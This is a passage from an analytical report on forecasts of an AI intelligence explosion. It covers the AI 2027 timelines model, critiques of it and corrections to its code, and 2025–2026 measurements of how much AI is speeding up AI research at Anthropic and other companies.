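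The trigger event is the arrival of a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the scenario's supporting documents, defines this as an AI system that a company could use 5% of its compute to run as 30 copies for each of its research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system does not have to be good at deciding which experiments are worth running.

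Three more milestones follow: a system that also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, one that far surpasses them, and one that far surpasses people at virtually everything. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Eli Lifland explained how the forecasters timed these steps. They estimated how long the company's human staff would need to get from one milestone to the next without using their new AI, then divided by how much the AI would speed them up. As Lifland roughly remembered it, the first step would take people three years and a superhuman coder would make research five times as fast, so the step would take about seven months. The forecast includes the feedback loop because each milestone brings a larger speed-up.

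This part of the forecast assumes that the company gets no new chips, so it describes a software intelligence explosion. The estimates of the speed-ups came partly from surveys of AI researchers. The estimates of human working times were rougher, and Lifland considered them the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know even how to ask people how long they would take to invent something that does not exist.

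In the story the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than the forecasters' medians. When they allowed for everything they could think of, Lifland's median was 2030, Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, and that of three outside forecasters was 2033. But 2027 was still among the most likely single years in their models, because the later possibilities were spread thinly over several decades.

Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated METR's time horizons to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. In early 2025 the best public system could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and they put the horizon's doubling time at 4.5 months. They disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's kind of task. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of working time, and Lifland's was ten years.

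Two assumptions made their curve rise faster than an ordinary exponential. One was that each doubling might be easier than the last, even if people did all the research. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. The other, and the only one that is a feedback loop, was that AI would increasingly speed up the research. They assumed this speedup in every case.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

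Suppose that an AI can do one-hour tasks, that its time horizon takes four months to double, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and n of them take:

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, the total approaches 40 months but never exceeds it, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table compares this with a time horizon that doubles every four months throughout. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year 2,000.

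| Time horizon | Doublings from one hour | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 7.4 | 22 months | 30 months |
| One year | 11.0 | 27 months | 44 months |
| Ten years | 14.3 | 31 months | 57 months |
| A thousand years | 20.9 | 36 months | 84 months |
| Infinite | no limit | 40 months | never |

If doubling times shrink, the forecast depends little on how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to do. Raising the requirement from one month to ten years adds nine months to the wait, compared with 27 months if doubling times stay constant. The rate at which they shrink matters more. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon takes 25 months to reach one month and 80 months to become infinite. If each takes 15% less, those figures fall to 19 and 27 months. Several years of data might not distinguish these two cases, even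 though their dates for an infinite horizon are more than four years apart.

Lifland gives two reasons to expect each doubling to take less time than the last. The first is that long projects depend on a common set of skills, such as planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that can finish a hundred-year project already has most of the skills for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require learning many unrelated things. The second is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite time horizon. An ordinary exponential never reaches infinity, so the curve must at some point bend upwards.

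The second argument is sound if such an AI will ever exist, but it does not show when the bend begins. Lifland also expected the drop in AI's success rate between short and long tasks to become less steep as the skills for long projects improved. He acknowledged that this did not yet seem to be happening. The 10% was a guess that had seemed "roughly reasonable".

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the model and its code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) showed that the date of the infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the rate at which doubling times shrink, not on the starting ability. With the published values, it comes after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, before counting any help from AI. Someone who reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead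 of 15 minutes still got a median date of 2035.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the difficulty of a doubling depends on the level of ability, not the date, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In the example above, an AI that began with one-second tasks would start about twelve doublings further back. Its first doubling would take about 14 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 139 months instead of 40. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it also means that the model's accuracy depends on how well the forecasters know the difficulty of each doubling, and they had no measurements for tasks longer than a few hours.

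titotal made this problem plain by fitting two curves to METR's data. Both had three adjustable quantities, both rose faster than exponentially, and both matched the past about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. There were only eleven data points, and titotal thought that no one should fit anything more complicated than an ordinary exponential to so few. The AI Futures Project liked this demonstration but kept its curve, and said that it should have given the shrinking doublings more than 45%. It rested this on the arguments about skills, since it agreed that the recent speed-up in the data was weak evidence.

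The objection most relevant to the intelligence explosion concerned the other source of acceleration, AI speeding up its own development. Even the case labelled "exponential" assumed this speed-up, so none of the model's results showed what would happen without it. When titotal ran the speed-up backwards from 2025, research in 2022 came out at about 0.6 times the pace it would have had with no AI at all. AI tools can't have slowed research that much, and Jurkovic himself estimated that they had made progress in algorithms 3% to 30% faster.

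The cause was an error in the code. The forecasters assumed that AI made research about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrived. They meant the excess over 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a speed-up of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which gives 3.06. Correcting this error alone moved the median forecast about nine months later.

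Another reader, Peter Johnson, had already prompted a larger correction. The model treated a twofold boost to research as twofold progress, even though ideas get harder to find. Lifland and Jurkovic report that correcting this delayed the median by 13 months. With all the corrections, Lifland's median in the time horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the delay came from the two changes that weakened the loop.

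Some of titotal's complaints were about presentation. The forecasters had a second model, based on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, and described fitting a curve to the scores. The simulation used only dates that the forecasters had chosen after looking at the curve, not the curve itself. Neither model produced a widely shared graph of the time horizon in *AI 2027*, and the code that drew it contained a separate mistake. The forecasters agreed that the graph should have come from the model and clarified the description of RE-Bench.

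They rejected titotal's broader view that people should not base important decisions on a model with so little support. They replied that anyone choosing a career has to assume something about when AI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They added that errors of this size are normal in a young field, and that correcting some key estimates in Davidson's model seemed to bring its median for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030. Their reply is a good argument for publishing such models, but errors this large are also a reason to put very little weight on the particular year a model produces.

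### Taking the loop out

The original time horizon model makes it easy to separate the two sources of acceleration, because it first calculates how much progress is needed and only then how long that will take. It measures progress in months at the pace of 2024. Let P be the total needed and p the amount made so far. The model attributes half of progress to algorithms, which AI speeds up by a factor V, and half to compute, which it does not. Progress therefore runs at (1 + V)/2 times the 2024 pace, and as the forecasters intended it:

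V = 1 + 0.1 × 75^(p/P)

time needed = ∫ 2 dp / (1 + V), from 0 to P

Without the loop, V stays at 1 and the time needed is P. With the loop, the intended formula gives a time of 0.65 P. The published code contained an error that reduced the time to 0.52 P, so the loop as published cut the wait almost in half.

P is based on Lifland's central values. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings, and he added four months for making the system fast and cheap enough. The table shows how long after April 2025 a superhuman coder would arrive. It uses only central values and leaves out Johnson's correction, which would weaken the loop further.

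| How the time horizon doubles | No speed-up from AI | Speed-up as intended | Speed-up as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4.5 months | 77 months | 50 months | 40 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 41 months | 27 months | 21 months |

The published loop moves the superhuman coder's arrival from September 2031 to August 2028 in the top row, and from September 2028 to January 2027 in the bottom row. Replacing constant doublings with shrinking ones moves the date about as much as adding the loop does, and the forecast reaches early 2027 only with both changes.

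The old objection about an unexplained event applies differently to the two parts of such a date. The 77 months come from extending a measured trend, and a critic can ask whether the trend will last and whether ten years is the right requirement. The months that the loop removes depend on how much AI will help researchers before the milestone. People can measure that help as it grows, so it is not unexplained, but the final value of 8.5 describes a system that nobody has built. Lifland's 80% interval for that value ran from 2.5 to 40. In the top row, using 2.5 would change the intended 50 months to 63, and using 40 would change it to 39.

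The same test gives a different result for Aschenbrenner. Without the loop, his automated researcher still arrives in 2027, but the decade of algorithmic progress that the loop would have sped up takes a full ten years. Superintelligence therefore moves from before 2030 to the late 2030s. For Davidson, the test would be to let investment grow as before while people continue to do all the research. Full automation, and every other milestone after AI reaches 20% of tasks, would then come later.

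Removing the loop gets harder once AI has begun to help with research, because the trend already includes AI's contribution. The AI Futures Project ran into this problem in 2026. Its newer model had treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve alone, then added AI's help on top. This counted some of that help twice and made the forecast too early. Anyone who extends a trend from 2026 has to estimate how much of it is due to AI.

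### Later models and later dates

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* models with the *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, in significant part because it assumed a weaker loop before that point. The new model also used a less demanding trigger event, the "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

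After that event, the new model relies mainly on research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments. Lifland told AXRP that if only coding sped up, research would soon run short of compute for experiments, so even unlimited coding would make it only about 15 times as fast. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The condition for an explosion is still r > 1, though the model writes it in different symbols. Lifland based the value of taste largely on surveys that asked how much better a company's best researchers are than its typical ones. In 2026 he put the ratio at about 4.

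Separating coding from taste makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but the forecast date still depends heavily on the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and that changing one of them, the rate at which doublings get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts almost complete automation of AI research in about 2032.

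New data then brought the dates forward again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing quickly with new AI systems, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. None of these changes revised the assumed strength of the feedback loop.

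By then METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best systems, and forecasters still disagreed about the shape of the curve. The group's latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), therefore gives most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The simplest version assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

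log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

This gives a date in the first half of 2028. The requirement is less uncertain than one stated as a time horizon, which could be anything from a month to many years, but the starting point is no less uncertain. If uplift had been 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give about 44 months. If uplift had been 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and had doubled every 3.5 months, the calculation would give nine months.

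The group also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue, and found that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. This agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. It is only modest evidence, because the same few people chose the values for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have leaned towards the answers they expected.

The latest dates are slightly earlier than those of the first quarter. A reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away, or about the beginning of 2029 at the latest. A third forecaster in the group gave an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it down. The group now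 also accounts for the time needed to train each new system, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

The same reader observed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates had not converged as the event approached, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The two share a model, a team and most of their evidence but still differ by about two years, which suggests that their dates depend heavily on judgment.

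### *AI 2027* against the record

The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at about 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario, *AI 2027*. The group judged the chapter on early 2026, about AI taking over coding, to be very accurate, but not the chapter on mid-2026, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had grown much less than the scenario predicted, at least in the survey the group had chosen as its measure. As of early December 2026, three months before the scenario's superhuman coder is due, no company has announced a system that meets the definition.

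The group also used the comparison to forecast when an automated coder would arrive: mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace, or early 2028 at 60%. But slowing the whole story evenly preserves its acceleration, so this method assumes the feedback loop and cannot test it. Progress in the story speeds up most during 2027, after coding is automated. A world in which AI gave researchers only modest help could have followed the story closely through 2026 and still depart from it in 2027, when the explosion is due.

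The measure most relevant to the loop is how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In the story, AI was already speeding up this research by a factor of 1.5 by early 2026. Compared with the story, actual progress has been much slower on this measure than on the others, partly because the group has since concluded that AI was helping less at the start than it had believed in 2025.

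## Signs of the feedback loop inside AI companies, 2025 to 2026

AI companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, something forecasters used to guess. Their figures describe three quantities that people often confuse:

- the share of the research work that AI does
- the speed-up, or how much faster research goes with AI's help than without it
- acceleration, or whether AI systems are improving faster than they did before

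AI can do a large share of a project's tasks without speeding the project up much. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the tasks, but those tasks used to take only a tenth of the time, the project goes at most about 11% faster. A company can also progress faster for reasons other than AI's contribution, such as buying more chips. Neither a large share of tasks done by AI nor faster progress is enough for an intelligence explosion, because the gains would also have to compound.

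### How much of the research AI does

The most detailed figures on AI's share of AI research and development come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company rated the role of Claude, its AI model, on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At the lowest level, AL0, people work without AI. At AL4 the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise, and at AL5 it works with no human involvement. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Chan and colleagues note that Claude had led only 1% five months earlier.

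IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated how far AI had automated it.

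Rating errors alone probably don't explain a rise from 1% to 26%, but the exact level is much less certain, partly because Claude was judging Claude's role. Collaborative work made up roughly two-thirds of the total, so a small change in where the rater drew the line between collaborating and leading could change the 26% figure substantially. The other 74% may also contain most of the decisions that determine whether a project succeeds.

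Even if the figure is accurate, it is far below the share that an explosion from software alone would need, which is more than 80% if returns r are 1.25. The two shares are not quite comparable, because one is of tasks and the other is of effort, but the gap between them is large.

OpenAI used a different measure, reporting in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, according to Chan and colleagues. Sceptics have used OpenAI's data to argue the opposite. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a summary of the debate, the economics writer Noah Smith cites Theo Jaffee's observation that AI had not fully automated even the smaller research tasks. The two claims are compatible, because a system that usually succeeds at a task lasting several days can save a great deal of work even if someone still has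 to check the result and deal with the failures.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share is a limited measure of AI's contribution to research, because coding is only part of research and some of the code may be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

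### How good AI is at research

Researchers also have to decide which experiment to run next and what its result means. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on such decisions by giving it difficult points from real research sessions and comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

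In another of the company's experiments, AI agents closed 97% of a gap in performance on a research task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but their compute cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. This is impressive, though the agents could measure their progress with a score, which many research problems don't have.

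### How much faster researchers work

METR first tried to measure the speed-up from AI in early 2025, in a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. On average the developers took about a fifth longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about a fifth faster.

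The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measurement of AI tools, because the models have improved so much. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that newer models do speed developers up. It also gives two reasons why the same kind of trial no longer works. First, some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help them a lot. The study therefore missed the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed. Second, many developers had started to run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

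The trial's other finding, that people misjudge how much AI helps them, still matters because much of the later evidence comes from surveys. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR put the question. Respondents thought the figure had been 1.3 in March 2025 and expected it to be 2.5 in March 2027. The median reported change in speed was larger, at 3 times, presumably because some of the extra work was not worth much. METR listed reasons to doubt the size of these estimates.

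Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates, with a median of 4 times their former output in March 2026. METR had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk.

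Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from output. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Let M be the increase in code, β the share of working time that researchers used to spend on coding, and U the increase in the amount of research each person gets done. Under a standard economic model,

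U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. This result depends little on how easily coding can replace other research work. If the two had to be done in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could at most double the amount of code, because half the working time went to other work. The eightfold rise therefore rules out fixed proportions. If coding could easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time on it, and a fourfold speed-up per hour would explain the eightfold rise. Across a wide range of assumptions between these extremes, U stays between about 2.6 and 3.1.

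The eightfold figure is the weaker part of the estimate. AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines, with a very wide margin of error. Correcting for this lowers the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold and U to roughly 2. Researchers may also produce code of little use, such as an elaborate web page for following a single experiment. But the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagreed.

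### From faster researchers to faster progress

If researchers work 2.5 times as fast but have no more chips, AI progress speeds up by less than 2.5 times. How much less depends on the strength of the compute bottleneck. Kwa used a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety. With U again the speed-up of the researchers and K the increase in compute, the overall speed-up is:

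U^0.55 × K^0.45

With compute fixed, researchers have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around 8. Anthropic had estimated about 40 times, roughly ten times the speed-up it observed. The table shows what each estimate implies for researchers who work 2.5 times as fast, using the same kind of formula for each.

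| Estimate | Researcher speed-up needed to double progress | Overall speed-up when researchers are 2.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Redwood Research's guess | 5 times | 1.5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic | about 40 times | 1.2 times |

Redwood Research was very sceptical of Anthropic's figure and expected researchers who worked 40 times as fast to much more than double progress. Nobody has measured these exponents directly, so the same level of staff productivity could mean a modest boost to progress or nearly a doubling.

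Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during 2026. In April it described the effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that by August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less sure in the unpublished version of its August risk report, which, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), gave a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

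METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Kwa pointed out that a threshold based on AI's contribution can miss most of an acceleration. Suppose compute grows eightfold in two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, the extra compute would make progress about 2.5 times as fast, and the faster researchers would double that. Progress would then be about five times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a factor of 2.

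### Whether progress has accelerated

Benjamin Todd's review of early 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies he tracked grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The growth rate rose because Anthropic became a larger part of the total, not because either Anthropic or OpenAI grew faster. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI at a fairly steady 3- to 4-fold. Todd thought that researchers had become more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

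Acceleration in AI capabilities would be a sign of compounding feedback only if it continued. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several kinds of curve to measures of AI ability. Some are straight lines with a single break, which is what one would expect if a new technique, such as training models to reason at length, had permanently sped up progress. Others bend upwards throughout, as they would if each gain made the next one come sooner.

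The best evidence on this question comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

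The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison would understate what its models can do.

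METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. As a rough calculation, if the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old pace. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, the same figure that Greenblatt's formula gives for Kwa's estimate. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because Kwa's estimate is for the spring and METR's is for the autumn, and researchers already had some help from AI in the years METR used for comparison.

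Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, took METR's findings as a sign that little time was left, and wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. But a single lasting jump would also produce a year at double speed. A speed-up that kept growing with each new generation of models would be a stronger sign of compounding.

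### Chan and Naam on the strength of the loop

Two assessments published a day apart in late September 2026 drew very different conclusions from the available evidence. Chan and colleagues wrote on September 28 that preliminary evidence suggested the loop could "radically accelerate" AI progress. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, adds that they cited tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also calculated that once AI could do expert-level research, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

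Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the pioneers considered an explosion far from certain and listed things that might prevent it, including compute shortages, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs. Their paper argues that governments should prepare for an explosion as a serious possibility, an argument that doesn't require showing that one is likely.

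Ramez Naam, who had argued in 2014 that each improvement in intelligence would be harder than the last, estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expected AI to keep improving extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and acknowledged that he could be wrong and that better data were needed.

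Naam's estimate is easier to interpret in terms of Yudkowsky's multiplier k. A loop just strong enough to sustain itself has a k of 1, so one that is 5 to 10 times too weak has a k of 0.2 to 0.1. An improvement worth 10 units would then lead to later ones that brought the total to 12.5 units at most:

10 / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5

10 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 11.1

The loop would be real and useful to the companies, but it would add only 11% to 25% to what people achieved in other ways.

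Smith lists the evidence behind Naam's view. In OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of the research process. Each increase in AI's ability should bring a smaller increase in the pace of research, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Companies have to spend exponentially more on compute and other resources to keep up the pace. When Naam wrote, he saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

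Naam's number counts less against a future explosion if AI does only a small part of the research. In the growth models, the strength of the software loop is AI's share of the research multiplied by r. If AI did all the research and the loop's strength were only 0.1 to 0.2, r would also be 0.1 to 0.2. That is well below Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6, and below the roughly 0.3 that Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI gives after correction for a fixed supply of chips. But if AI did only a sixth of the research, an r of 1.2 would also give a strength of 0.2, and full automation would then raise the strength to 1.2, past the threshold.

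Naam asked whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, so his conclusion depends on r being very low. Data from a period when people still did most of the work can't easily establish that, because the loop would look weak whether r was low or high. His estimate describes the loop's strength in 2026 better than the strength it would have after automation.

METR's assessment, which appeared five weeks later, weakens Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating but does not refute the rest of his argument. The 1.4-fold acceleration for all developers is much smaller than Anthropic's, and one company could progress twice as fast even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself.

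The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accepted that progress had accelerated. By Smith's account, they showed that each unit of progress also required more and more research spending, and their model suggested that ideas in AI research were getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out, because the loop fades only if the required spending rises faster than AI's capacity to do research.

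The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for a much stronger loop by comparing AI research with mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 they were solving some of the most famous open problems. Patel thinks this happened because mathematicians and computers can check the answers, so companies can give AI thousands of rounds of practice. He argues that results in AI research can be checked and practised on in the same way, and that the field also rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

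The comparison is good for small experiments, where a system can find out within hours whether a change to the training method works, but weaker for large ones. A computer can often check a proof in minutes on ordinary hardware, while a company may have to commit thousands of chips for weeks to learn whether an idea helps the largest models. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but accepts that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive in ordinary jobs as a result.

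Other critics doubt that large numbers of AI researchers would achieve as much as the models predict. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI will become central to AI development, but that friction will keep the gains from compounding, because adding agents and compute brings more repetition and waste. Naam made a similar argument in a follow-up about swarms of agents. This corresponds to a low value of λ in the growth equation, the term for duplicated effort. If λ were 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers would make only about eight times as much progress.

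### What outsiders can check

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why such disagreements persist. Some observers see researchers' use of AI as the beginning of the loop that Good described. Others compare it to the change from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets, which made people far more productive without causing an explosion. CSET concluded that evidence might not show in advance which view is right, and that governments and researchers needed better indicators.

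Both views predict similar figures in the early stages, with AI doing a growing share of the work and researchers getting faster. Their predictions differ later. If AI is just a very good tool, its contribution should level off once it has taken over coding and other routine work, because people's judgment would then limit progress. If the loop is compounding, AI should go on to take over the choice of experiments, and the speed-up should keep growing even when companies add compute no faster than before. Anthropic's test of next steps is therefore a more useful indicator than the share of code AI writes.

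Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much they have automated, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and any use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. They also want auditors to work inside the companies. Anthropic has said it will admit independent evaluators from several organisations.

AI companies can still withhold important evidence from the public. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's assessment before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. Readers therefore cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. Much of the removed evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

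In interviews published in March 2026, 17 of 25 AI researchers predicted that AI companies and governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The researchers' most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up progress out of public view. The researchers disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" for AI development, but almost all favoured measures to make it more transparent.

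### Claims that the singularity has begun

Some people think the intelligence explosion has already started. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "the takeoff has started". He argued that scientists were already using AI to speed up AI research and called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, though he acknowledged that no AI was rewriting its own code without people.

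Whether Altman was right depends on what "singularity" means. Kurzweil uses the word for the culmination of a long acceleration in technology, which has no sharp starting point, so it is hard to say what would prove Altman wrong. If the word means an intelligence explosion, the claim was premature. More than a year later, Claude still did none of Anthropic's measured research with full autonomy. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) quotes the investor Ben Horowitz as saying four conditions for AI models to build improved successors remained unmet. AI helps build better AI, which probably speeds up progress, but nobody has shown that the gains compound.

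The claim has fared badly in Vinge's sense, the point past which people cannot predict the future, because *AI 2027*, published two months before Altman's essay, got much of the next year roughly right.
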